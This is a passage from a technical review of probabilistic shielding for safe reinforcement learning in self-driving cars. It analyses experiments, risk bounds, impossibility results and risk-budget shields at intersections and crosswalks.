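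A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the network chooses them works with any algorithm, but it can distort what the network learns. For example, if the network chooses to accelerate but the shield brakes instead, crediting the resulting reward to accelerating teaches the network the wrong effect of that action. The review recommends crediting the reward to the action the car actually took. Brorholt and colleagues found that using a shield to restrict the choices during training gave better results than using one only to correct a finished policy. A policy trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield will later replace.

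Their experiments also include a case where a large penalty failed. A program had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 if the ball came to rest. It learned to hit sparingly, about 48 times in two minutes, but its strategy could still let the ball stop.

Q-learning can still find the best policy among those a shield allows, provided that the shield's rules stay fixed, because the shielded problem is also an MDP, with fewer actions to choose from. Bouton and colleagues note that the Q-values stay inaccurate in states that the shielded car rarely or never visits. These inaccurate values do no harm in states with no allowed action, because the fallback takes over there.

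Shields can also speed up learning. Jansen and colleagues report that their learner needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes with a shield. Bouton and colleagues saw no collisions in training, and their shielded learner collected as much reward as the unshielded one, although it had fewer actions to choose from.

But a shield that is too strict keeps the agent from getting useful experience. The review shows this with a simulated delivery drone that has to fly past buildings and at each step has a 5% chance of being blown off course by the wind. The shields limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With a limit of 0%, it had to fly around the buildings and earned less.

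### The simulated left turns

Bouton and colleagues compared four policies, running each one 10,000 times in each of three scenarios. The shielded random policy picks any action from the safe action set. The rule-based driver follows hand-written rules similar to those the other cars follow. Ordinary learning uses a collision penalty and no shield, and shielded learning uses the method described above.

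| Scenario and policy | Collisions (%) | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian only** | | |
| Shielded random | 0.00 | 77.06 |
| Rule-based | 0.05 | 41.83 |
| Ordinary learning | 0.63 | 22.71 |
| Shielded learning | 0.00 | 17.24 |
| **Car only** | | |
| Shielded random | 0.00 | 76.28 |
| Rule-based | 2.18 | 26.62 |
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 14.80 |
| Shielded learning | 0.00 | 22.44 |
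| **Car and pedestrian** | | |
| Shielded random | 0.00 | 87.30 |
| Rule-based | 3.62 | 42.05 |
| Ordinary learning | 0.96 | 22.16 |
| Shielded learning | 0.00 | 28.47 |

The random policy is a useful check on the shield. A trained policy might avoid collisions because it has learned to drive well, but a random policy has learned nothing, so its lack of collisions is due to the shield. Because the shield prevented collisions even with random actions, training was also free of collisions from the start, when the learner's choices are little better than random.

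With both another car and a pedestrian present, the car trained with a shield had no collisions in 10,000 runs and took 28.47 steps on average. The car trained without a shield crashed in 96 runs and took 22.16 steps, so the shielded car needed 28% more time. The shielded car was still about a third faster than the rule-based driver, which crashed in 362 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the shielded car's risk of crashing in a run. Even at that risk, it would crash about 32 times less often than the car trained without a shield.

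Across all three scenarios, shielded learning completed 30,000 runs without a collision, so the average of its three risks is below 3/30,000, or 0.0001. That matches the required threshold, but only for an equal mix of the scenarios. One risk could still be well above 0.0001 if the other two were lower.

The calculation doesn't cover the scenario with both road users, so the test runs matter more there. Bouton and colleagues call their combination of the two smaller models suboptimal, since it ignores how the car and the pedestrian react to each other. It can also allow dangerous actions. For example, an oncoming car may be approaching while a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk beyond its lane. The model without the pedestrian allows the ego vehicle to accelerate because it can clear the lane in time, and the model without the car allows it because the ego vehicle can still stop before the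 crosswalk. With both road users present, however, the ego vehicle stops in the path of the oncoming car. Even without such a conflict, two risks just under 0.0001 can add up to almost 0.0002. The follow-up paper's joint model avoids this problem.

Both learned policies were safer and faster than the rule-based driver in the two scenarios with a car. With only a pedestrian, ordinary learning was faster but had 63 collisions in 10,000 runs, compared with 5 for the rule-based driver, a difference far too large to be chance. Bouton and colleagues' summary that both learned policies beat the rule-based driver in safety and speed is therefore wrong for that scenario. Their follow-up paper supports this interpretation, concluding that learning without a shield was no safer than simple rules.

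In the pedestrian scenario, shielded learning was, oddly, both safer and faster than ordinary learning, taking 17.24 steps against 22.71. A shield only removes options, so the ordinary learner could have followed the same policy. That policy reaches the goal sooner and had no collisions in the tests, so it should also earn more under any reward that favours speed and penalizes collisions. Ordinary learning therefore failed to find the best policy available to it, perhaps because it had to learn about collisions and speed at the same time. Better training might narrow the gap in safety as well as speed.

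With only a car, the shield prevented 20 collisions in 10,000 turns but made the average turn 52% longer, increasing it from 14.80 steps to 22.44. This comparison used a single safety threshold, so it can't show how the slowdown changes with the threshold.

### A shield in a realistic simulator

In the experiments of Bouton and colleagues, the simulator followed the same behavioural rules as the model used to compute the shield. Cano Córdoba tested a probabilistic shield with a more detailed car model in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. According to the thesis, this was the first use of such a shield in a realistic driving simulation. The car followed a planned path through a parking lot where pedestrians were walking. A controller trained by reinforcement learning operated the steering and the pedals, and the shield could override only the pedals.

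The model of the car came from a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular vehicle. Cano Córdoba picked 11 speeds from 0 to 10 m/s and 7 pedal positions, and ran the digital twin 100 times for each combination, with small random variations in speed and pedal position. The share of runs that produced a given change in speed became its transition probability. The random variations partly account for the grid by representing the shield's uncertainty about where the car is within a cell. But 100 runs are too few to estimate the probabilities of rare outcomes accurately. An outcome that never occurred in the 100 runs could still have a probability of up to 0.03.

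The pedestrian model is cruder. At every step, it gives each pedestrian a new random velocity that doesn't depend on the last one. The standard deviation in each direction is 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that real pedestrians keep some of their momentum but considers the error small at walking speed.

The error matters more for someone who walks steadily. With a new velocity every half second, for example, the modelled elderly pedestrian mostly moves back and forth, and after five seconds is only about 1.6 metres from the start in any given direction. A real pedestrian crossing at 1 m/s covers 5 metres in that time. The model gives a probability of less than one in a thousand to walking that far in that direction. The shield reduces the error by updating the pedestrian's position at every step, but it keeps underestimating how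 far the person will go next.

The thesis uses a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, which keeps the models small. The car may take only actions that every shield allows. Two pedestrians could leave it with no allowed action if it had to accelerate to avoid one and brake to avoid the other, and the thesis doesn't define what happens then. This never occurred in the experiments, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking-lot speeds. Hard braking is less reliably safe when a car is turning left across faster traffic.

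The shield also uses a different kind of threshold. Bouton and colleagues require a success probability above λ itself. Cano Córdoba compares each action with the best one available and allows it if

$$P(s,a) \ge \lambda \cdot \max_{a'} P(s,a')$$

where P(s, a) is now the highest probability of avoiding a collision within a fixed number of steps. For a single pedestrian, the safe action set can never be empty, since the best action always passes. But the rule is looser in exactly the states where the car is already in danger. In an example from the thesis, λ is 0.6 and the best action avoids a collision with probability 0.75. An absolute threshold would allow only actions with a probability of at least 0.6, while the relative one allows anything down to 0.45. The difference persists for strict thresholds. If λ is 0.9999 and the best action has a probability of 0.99995, the relative rule allows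 a risk of 0.00015, half as much again as the absolute one.

Cano Córdoba compared the shield with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the expected time to collision becomes too short. He generated 20 random arrangements of pedestrians and ran each for 20 seconds with the emergency brake, the shield, or both. The averages were:

| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
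| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. The shield alone had the lowest jerk and used the brake pedal least, which fits a system that intervenes earlier and more gently. Adding the shield more than halved the time the emergency brake was active, a large difference compared with the variation between runs. The evidence for a smoother ride is weaker. The jerk values have standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.65, so with 20 runs each, a difference of 0.35 could be chance unless the shield reduced jerk consistently in the same arrangements. The two systems together braked the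 most and left the car furthest from its goal, and Cano Córdoba suggests the combination may be too cautious.

The comparison can't show which system prevents more collisions. Each arrangement would have led to a collision without intervention, but the thesis does not report how many collisions occurred with intervention. Even 20 runs without a collision would only show that the risk of one in such arrangements is below about 14%.

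## Why a limit on each action does not limit the whole crossing

Restricting the learner to the safe action set does not ensure that the trained policy has the 0.9999 guarantee, although Bouton and colleagues conclude that it does. The table's values are based on taking only the safest actions afterwards, but the learner may take another risk at the next step, and the shield again evaluates that risk as if it were the last one.

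Suppose the ego vehicle can pull into the middle of the intersection with a 0.00008 chance of hitting the oncoming car. From the middle, it can wait for a pedestrian at no risk, or drive through ahead of the pedestrian with a 0.00008 chance of a collision. The table gives "pull in" a value of 0.99992, because the safest continuation is to wait for the pedestrian. One step later, it also gives "drive through" a value of 0.99992, because it no longer counts the risk from the oncoming car. With λ = 0.9999, the shield allows both actions, but a vehicle that takes both has about a 0.00016 chance of a collision, above the limit of 0.0001.

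### How the risk adds up

The guarantee that does hold is weaker, and its proof is short. Let V(s) be the highest achievable probability of success from state s. Let W_k(s) be the lowest probability of success if the learner makes k free choices from the safe action sets and the ego vehicle then follows the safest policy. With no free choices, W_0(s) = V(s). With one more choice,

$$W_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in \mathrm{Act}(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,W_k(s')$$

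If Act(s) is empty, the only action to consider is the fallback, which is the safest one.

The claim is that W_k(s) ≥ λᵏV(s). It is true for k = 0. If it holds for k, the sum above is at least λᵏ times the sum of T(s, a, s′)V(s′), and that sum is the table value P(s, a). For an action in the safe set, P(s, a) exceeds λ, and therefore also λV(s), because V(s) is at most 1. For the fallback, P(s, a) equals V(s). Either way, W_{k+1}(s) ≥ λᵏ⁺¹V(s), which completes the induction. If the safe action set is not empty at the start, the learner's opening choice has a table value above λ itself, so T free choices leave a success probability of at least

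$$\lambda^{T}$$

For λ = 0.9999 and T = 100 this is 0.990, which permits almost 1% failures, or about a hundred times the intended risk.

No better bound is possible in general. A slow crossing might offer, at each of 100 steps, a riskless action and a slightly faster one with a 0.00009 chance of a collision. The faster action's risk is always below the threshold, but a car that takes it every time crashes in 0.9% of its crossings.

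Rewarding speed encourages the learner to drive like that. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, arriving one step earlier raises the return by about 1%, while a collision risk of 0.00009 lowers it by 0.009%. The faster action therefore raises the expected return if it saves more than about a hundredth of a step on average, and the learner can take many such actions because the threshold limits the risk of each one separately.

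The turns that Bouton and colleagues simulated took far fewer than 100 steps. Each free choice adds less than 0.0001 to the risk, so if every run ends in a collision or an arrival, the risk of a run is below 0.0001 times the average number of choices. With one other car, the trained policy needed 22.44 steps on average. Even if the grid introduces no error, the shield guarantees only that the risk is below about 0.0022. The 10,000 test runs without a collision put the risk below 0.0003, so for this policy the tests are better evidence of safety than the proof.

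The tests also suggest that actions with a risk just under the limit are rare in the simulated scenario. With one other car, the shielded random policy took 76.28 steps on average, so the limit on each action would permit up to 76 collisions in 10,000 runs, but there were none. That is reassuring about the simulator, but another intersection could have more of these small risks, and a trained policy is better than a random one at finding them.

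If a crossing never takes more than 100 steps, a stricter threshold of 0.999999 for each action guarantees a success probability of at least 0.9999 for the whole crossing. But in the earlier example of the wide and narrow gaps, no action has a success probability above 0.99995, so none passes. The fallback then makes every decision and the learner has nothing to learn, even though a car that goes only in wide gaps would comfortably meet the original requirement.

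The designer can also leave the shield as it is and check the trained policy in the model. Repeating the same updates as before, but with the policy's own action in place of the safest one, gives the policy's actual success probability on the grid. But this check comes after training and doesn't measure the risks taken during it.

### A car that waits forever

A worse failure is possible in the two-gap example. The shield allows waiting at every step in both gaps because the car can still go in a later wide gap. A policy that always waits therefore uses only allowed actions, but it satisfies "no collision until the goal is reached" with probability 0 because it never reaches the goal.

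This is consistent with the bound just proved, which assumes that the safest policy takes over after T choices. If the car waits 100 times, or a million times, and then drives as safely as possible, it still succeeds with probability 0.99995. The same holds for any finite number of waits, so the policy fails only if it never stops waiting. The sum of the added risks does not reflect this failure either, because each wait adds exactly zero.

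The car moves because the reward makes going in a wide gap worth more than waiting. Progress therefore depends on successful training, and the shield contributes nothing to it. That dependence is not a problem if the requirement is only "never collide". But risk still accumulates over the crossing, whether or not the car is also required to reach the other side.

A deadline also removes the loophole, because waiting loses value as time runs out. In the example, waiting has a value of 0.999903 with 16 steps left and 0.999883 with 15, so the shield stops allowing it once 15 steps are left. The car must then go if the gap is wide. If the gap is narrow, no action passes the shield, and the fallback is to wait until the last step, when the car can only arrive by going. A car that waits for as long as the shield allows still succeeds with probability 0.999903. The deadline makes the model larger,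 because the state must include the number of steps left. With a deadline of 100 steps, the model with one other car grows from 161,772 states to about 16 million.

### Limits relative to the safest action

Jansen and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold. Their δ-shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action available. Let r(s, a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after taking action a. The shield allows a if

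$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r(s,a')$$

With δ = 1, only the safest actions are allowed, and with δ = 0, every action is. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. Cano Córdoba's similar relative threshold compares probabilities of success instead of risks, which gives very different limits when risks are small.

One advantage is that the safe action set is never empty, but the risk limit depends on the situation. If the safest action carries a risk of 0.01, a δ of 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 0.02. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that does, for any δ above zero.

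The δ-shield has the same flaw as the fixed threshold, because r(s, a) also assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, and the consequences can be worse. Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk, where braking now leaves a risk of 0.00005 and every step of delay doubles it. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the delay at each step, since braking one step later is only twice as risky as braking now. After 14 steps, the risk is 0.82. The same induction as before shows that T free choices can multiply the initial risk by up to 1/δᵀ, so the permitted risk can grow exponentially until it reaches 1. A fixed threshold stops this car early, because once the lowest achievable risk reaches 0.0001, no action passes and the fallback brakes.

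Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability. They describe a more cautious test that assumes the worst possible decisions after each action. An action that passes is safe whatever the learner does next, but some states can be left with no allowed action. In the two-gap example, even waiting fails the test, because the car might later cross in a narrow gap.

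The weakness also shows up in experiments. Heck and colleagues tested a variant of the δ-shield that limits the added risk by a fixed amount instead of a factor. In one test problem, a battery-powered device has to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. An agent trained without regard to safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. The probability was the same with the shield at all three limits tested, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2.

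Shields without memory are still used because they need only a table of states and actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows actions that can meet the threshold when past risk is ignored. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that such a shield ignores the risk a run has already accumulated, and accepts this to keep the computation tractable.

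### What memory can't repair

Memory solves part of the problem, because a shield that records how the ego vehicle pulled into the intersection can block it from also driving through ahead of the pedestrian. Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that use the whole history of a run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. They want a shield to keep every policy within the risk limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects the limit, but they prove that no shield can always do both.

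Their proof requires only two branches and is easy to adapt to a left turn. Suppose the ego vehicle meets an oncoming car in half of its crossings and a pedestrian in the other half. In either case, it can wait at no risk or go with a 0.0002 chance of a collision. The limit for the whole crossing is 0.0001.

| Policy | Meets a car | Meets a pedestrian | Risk per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | wait | 0.0001 |
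| B | wait | go | 0.0001 |
| C | go | go | 0.0002 |

Policies A and B both stay within the limit, so the shield must let A go when there is a car and B go when there is a pedestrian. But policy C behaves exactly like A in a run with a car and exactly like B in a run with a pedestrian. The shield cannot tell C apart from A or B in these runs, so it lets C go in both cases, and C has twice the permitted risk. If the shield blocks C in either case, it also blocks A or B there.

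A longer memory doesn't help, because the risk of a crossing is an average over all the branches that could have occurred, and the shield's memory contains only the one that did. Heck and colleagues prove that a model with five states is enough to create the conflict for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of exactly 0 the conflict disappears, because whether a branch is free of risk doesn't depend on what the policy does in other branches. This is why the original shields for absolute safety could have both properties.

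#### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since both properties together are impossible, a designer has to give up part of one. Heck and colleagues construct an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy takes the safest actions in all the branches that did not occur. It keeps a running total of what they call incurred risk:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,r(s_k, d_k) - r_{\min}(s_k)\,\bigr]$$

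Here h_k is the history up to step k and Pr(h_k) is its probability. The term in brackets is the risk that the agent's choice d_k adds, compared with the safest action in that state. The budget is the difference between the risk limit and the lowest achievable risk at the start. The agent may choose any action as long as the total stays within the budget. Once the budget is used up, only the safest actions are allowed.

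The numerical example has three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The last state has an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. A limit of 0.2 leaves a budget of 0.1. In the first state, the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two actions. The risky action would raise the total risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the coin toss gives an average risk of 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.045, which is within the budget, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

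Suppose the example continues for one more step and the agent always takes the risky action in the second state. If the coin selected the safe action earlier, this adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. If it selected the risky one and the agent survived, this adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the risky action in both cases. But the policy's overall risk is 0.2305, above the limit of 0.2, because each running total leaves out the risk taken in the other branch.

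The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the policy takes the worst possible action in every other branch. In the example, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, so the agent has to reduce that by 0.071 before it may take any risk. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the shield replaces the toss with the safe action. An agent that chooses the safe action itself reduces the worst-case risk to 0.19 and may then take any action in the second state.

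Every policy that a pessimistic shield allows respects the limit, but the shield also blocks some policies that would respect it. For example, taking the risk in the first state and playing safe in the second gives an overall risk of 0.19, which is within the limit, but the shield rejects the first move. At the left turn with two branches, the shield never lets the ego vehicle take a risk, because in each branch it assumes that the vehicle would have taken the risk in the other. When the ego vehicle meets a car, the shield assumes it would have gone ahead of the pedestrian, and when it meets a pedestrian, the shield assumes it would have gone ahead of the car.

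#### Saturated shields

A less wasteful option is to pick one of the acceptable policies and allow it. At the left turn, the shield could always let the ego vehicle go ahead of a car and make it wait for a pedestrian. It would then allow policy A and reject B. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow another policy without breaking the limit. There are usually many such shields, and another one here lets the ego vehicle go with probability one half in either branch, for an average risk that is also 0.0001.

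They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that produces a complete one directly. Their practical method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of situations and the agent's choices in them, adding one choice at a time to the allowed actions. After each addition, it computes the highest risk of any policy the shield allows, and undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The shield is safe at every stage and approaches a saturated one.

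The order of the log matters because risks of little use to the agent, if entered first, take up room that more valuable ones would need later. For example, a car that happens to meet a pedestrian on its first crossing could end up with a shield that never lets it go ahead of oncoming traffic.

The shield can also learn while the agent is driving, but it must change only between runs, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and allows it from the next run on. Heck and colleagues prove that allowing the choice immediately can let unsafe policies through, even though the enlarged shield would pass the same safety check. In the left turn, the shield would add "go ahead of the car" if the ego vehicle met a car, or "go ahead of the pedestrian" if it met a pedestrian instead. Each addition would pass the check on its own, but the ego vehicle would go in both cases, which is policy C again.

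### Dividing the permitted risk among possible futures

A simple way to limit the risk of the whole run, used in *RECREG* (2026), is to give each step its own risk budget and keep the sum of the budgets below the limit for the run. The limit holds because the probability that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. But the budgets are hard to choose. Dividing 0.0001 equally among 100 steps leaves 0.000001 for each, which is too little for the car to go even in a wide gap. A larger budget for the step when the wide gap comes would be enough, but nobody knows beforehand which step that will be.

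Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner divide the risk, according to what might happen next. They add a number q to the state, which is the probability of a violation that the learner may still use up from there. At the start, q is the risk limit. At each step, the learner chooses an action and also assigns a new budget q(s′) to every state that could follow. The shield accepts the choice under two conditions. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current one:

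$$\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q$$

Each state's risk budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, because a smaller budget would be impossible to keep to. A collision state has a risk of 1, so an action with a 0.00005 chance of a collision uses up at least that much of the budget.

Suppose the ego vehicle has a risk budget of 0.0001, and there is a 0.2 probability of dense traffic at the next moment. The learner can assign 0.0005 to that branch and zero to the rest, since 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. The car may then take an action with a risk of 0.0005 in dense traffic, but must drive without risk in all other cases. If even the most careful driving in the other branches carries a risk of 0.00002, the learner must assign them at least that much, and can assign at most 0.00042 to dense traffic.

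A fixed threshold of 0.9999 would block an action with a risk of 0.0005, even though the crossing as a whole stays within the limit. Thresholds on single actions forbid a larger risk even in a situation that rarely occurs, and they also allow a series of small risks that together exceed the limit.

The proof that budgets work is again by induction. It shows that from a state with budget q, the probability of a collision within n steps is at most q, whatever the learner chooses now or later. This is true for n = 0 because a collision state has a budget of 1 and any other state has no collision yet. If it is true for n steps, then the probability of a collision within n + 1 steps is the average, over the next states s′, of probabilities that are each at most q(s′). By the first condition, that average is at most q. The bound therefore holds for every n, and so for the whole run.

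Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate the lowest achievable risks as probabilities of failure instead of success, so stopping the updates early would underestimate the risks. They therefore use algorithms that give an upper bound. Their bound also ensures that the learner has at least one acceptable choice in every state.

#### Saving up risk

Budgets can produce behaviour that a designer might not expect. In the two-gap example, take "never collide" as the requirement and let the ego vehicle face a narrow gap with a budget of 0.0001. Going has a risk of 0.01, so it has to wait. With probability 0.3 the next gap is wide, and the learner assigns 0.00005 to that case, exactly what it needs in order to go. The remaining 0.000085 is for the case of another narrow gap, which has probability 0.7, so the budget there can be 0.000121. It keeps growing as long as the bad luck lasts:

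| Further narrow gaps in a row | Probability | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.00035 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0018 |
| 15 | 0.0047 | 0.0106 |

After 15 further narrow gaps, the car may accept a 1% chance of a collision without breaking the guarantee. Such a series occurs in only 0.47% of crossings, so the policy's total risk is 0.000097, just under the limit of 0.0001. But the passengers in that car face a risk a hundred times the limit. A limit on the probability of a collision over the whole crossing permits this because it applies to the average over all crossings.

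A designer who objects to this can cap the budget of each state, for example at 0.001, or at the lowest achievable risk if that is higher. The proof above still holds because a cap only removes choices. However, the car then has to keep waiting, and the cap rules out some policies that respect the overall limit.

#### Why this does not contradict the impossibility proof

Without such a cap, the budget shield rules out no safe policy. Any policy whose overall risk is within the limit can assign to each possible next state the exact risk it will run from there. The average of these numbers is its current risk, so the shield accepts every step. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues conclude that the best policy under their shield is also the best of all safe policies, if the lowest achievable risks are computed exactly. If these risks are approximated, the loss of reward shrinks to zero as the approximation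 improves, provided that some policy's risk is strictly below the limit.

This combination does not contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, because the two shields receive different information. Theirs receives the history and the current choice, and has to work with any policy. The budget shield also receives the risk budgets assigned to branches that have not happened yet. At the left turn, the learner has to assign these budgets before it knows whether it will meet a car or a pedestrian. Policy A assigns 0.0002 to the car and zero to the pedestrian, while policy B does the reverse. If a pedestrian appears under policy A, the budget of zero shows that the permitted risk was reserved for the car. Policy C would need 0.0002 for both, an average of 0.0002, which the shield rejects as soon as the budgets are assigned.

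The disadvantage is that the policy has to supply the budgets. A designer can add a shield from Heck and colleagues to any finished driving policy, but a budget shield needs a policy that was trained with it or whose future risks have been calculated. The policy's decisions also become more complicated. In the model of Bouton and colleagues, the other car has three possible random changes of acceleration and the pedestrian has three possible speeds. With both present, the learner would have to choose one of four accelerations and at least nine budgets at every step.

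Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a data-streaming task, several small grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states in its safety model. The shielded learner met its safety requirement in every environment, both during and after training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unrestricted learner, and the difference was larger where the shortest route to the goal led through lava and the learner had to find a detour. Their later work on robust shielding extends the budgets to models with uncertain probabilities.

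None of these environments contains traffic. The method also requires the ego vehicle to recognise, after each step, which of the possible next states has occurred, because that determines its new budget. If a parked van hides the crosswalk at an intersection, the vehicle can't tell whether the budget for "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" applies.

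## Hidden road users and crowded intersections

The shields described so far look up the current state in a table, so they require the position of every road user. Real sensors can't see through a parked van, and they sometimes miss a pedestrian in plain view or report one who isn't there. Crowded intersections are also a problem because the table grows exponentially with the number of road users. In their paper on scene decomposition, Bouton and colleagues handle both problems with approximations that make the system practical but weaken its guarantee.

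### From states to beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the state. It receives an observation o instead, which has probability O(o | s) in state s. From its observations, the agent maintains a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

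The sum gives the probabilities of where everyone may be after the action, and the factor O(o | s′) gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the crosswalk with probability 0.2. The detector misses a visible pedestrian in 10% of its readings and reports a nonexistent one in 10%, the same error rates that Bouton and colleagues simulated. One empty reading lowers the probability to

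$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.027$$

and four empty readings lower it to 0.00004. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a detector that misses someone in dark clothing once will probably miss them again. If a van hides the spot, an empty reading is equally likely with or without a pedestrian, so the probability stays at 0.2 however many readings arrive.

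Bouton and colleagues' model uses the belief only for what the sensors miss, and accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do in the transition probabilities. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats a pedestrian's intentions as hidden, as well as the pedestrian's existence and movement.

### Five networks and an absent road user

Bouton and colleagues estimate the belief with five recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one time step to the next and can therefore keep tracking a car after it disappears behind a building. Each network receives 16 numbers describing the observed ego vehicle, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It returns the estimated position, heading and speed of the car and the pedestrian, and the probability that each is present.

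The training data consisted of 3,000 simulated runs of 40 seconds each. Each of the five networks learned from a different part of the data, so their answers differ somewhat, and together these answers serve as the belief. New cars appear at a constant rate in the simulator, so the networks learned to raise the probability of a hidden car the longer an area stays out of sight.

Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that, because they knew the simulator's rules, a conventional tracking algorithm could have done the same job. They chose networks because a network can learn things that are hard to model by hand, such as how often cars emerge from a particular side street. They did not compare the two approaches or test how many networks are needed. They also assumed that the car's perception system never confuses one road user with another.

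The five estimates are a rough substitute for a probability distribution. Training minimised the squared error, which pushes each network towards the average of the possible positions. If a hidden car is equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres away, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 20 metres, where there is no car. All five networks may give this estimate, because their spread reflects differences between the networks and not the range of places where the car could be. The system has no calibrated bounds on predicted movement, which would at least limit how often such estimates are wrong.

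The ego vehicle also can't know how many road users are hidden, so Bouton and colleagues always add one car and one pedestrian that are marked as absent but may appear from a hidden area at any time.

### Dividing a crowded scene

The table of success probabilities covers the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian. For a crowded intersection, Bouton and colleagues form every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. Three cars, two pedestrians and one obstacle, plus the absent car and pedestrian, make 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 small scenes. For each action, the system computes a success probability and a Q-value in every scene and keeps the lowest of each:

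$$P(b,a) = \min_i P(b_i,a), \qquad Q(b,a) = \min_i Q(b_i,a)$$

The shield and the learner then work as before. Scenes with a distant car have high values, so that car does not affect the decision.

Including both a car and a pedestrian in each scene lets the system account for a car that yields to a pedestrian. It also removes the conflict, described earlier, between separate tables for the car and the pedestrian.

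The number of scenes grows only in proportion to the number of cars, while a joint table would grow exponentially. But with one pedestrian and more than about seven cars, choosing an action took longer than the 0.1 seconds available for each decision. Bouton and colleagues suggest evaluating the scenes in parallel or deciding only every 0.5 seconds. The slower rate would delay the response to a pedestrian who steps out, and a car travelling at 8 m/s covers 4 metres in half a second.

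### Why the estimates are too optimistic

Within each scene, the system averages the table's values over the belief:

$$P(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a)$$

The QMDP approximation averages the values P(s, a) over the possible states. Each value is calculated as if the ego vehicle will see the state at every later step and choose the best action. The approximation therefore assumes that all uncertainty about the state vanishes after one step.

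Suppose the ego vehicle has to cross two lanes of traffic coming from the left, and a parked bus hides a car that is equally likely to be in either lane. The table gives pulling into the first lane a safety probability of 1 in both cases, because the ego vehicle can then drive on if the car is in the first lane or stop if it is in the second. The average is also 1, so the shield allows the move. But if the bus still hides the car at the next step, the ego vehicle has to guess whether to drive on or stop, and it crashes half the time, although waiting at the line would have been safe.

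The approximation also gives the car no reason to edge forward for a better view, because it assumes the view will be perfect anyway. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their averages are too high, but argue that a car naturally gathers information as it moves towards its goal. This is often true, but in the example the car gets a better view only after it enters the first lane.

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, confirm that QMDP gives only an upper bound on the probability of success, whereas a guarantee needs a lower bound. They compute both by sampling beliefs that the agent can reach. On a problem with 12,545 states, in which a rover inspects rocks, the bounds came within 0.001 of each other in less than 90 seconds. The method did worse on a problem in which a drone had to avoid a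 ground robot that was often out of view. That problem has only 2,402 states, but the solver ran for three and a half hours and reached its memory limit with a gap of 0.019 between the bounds, which is 190 times the risk limit of 0.0001. The driving scene with one car and one pedestrian is far larger, with 23 million states.

Taking the lowest value across scenes causes a separate error. If the ego vehicle has a 0.9999 probability of avoiding each of eight road users, the lowest value is 0.9999, but the eight risks can add up to 0.0008. The guarantee for the whole crossing is then at best 0.9992, which allows eight times the permitted risk.

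Even 0.9992 holds only if one way of driving is safest with respect to all eight. Suppose the ego vehicle is turning left out of a side street, with one car coming from the left in the near lane and another from the right in the far lane. With only the car from the left, pulling out is safe because the ego vehicle can clear the near lane in time. With only the car from the right, it is safe because the ego vehicle can stop in the near lane and let that car pass. With both cars present, it can do neither. Pulling out has a high value in each single-car scene, so the minimum of the two values is also high, although a collision may be unavoidable when both cars are there.

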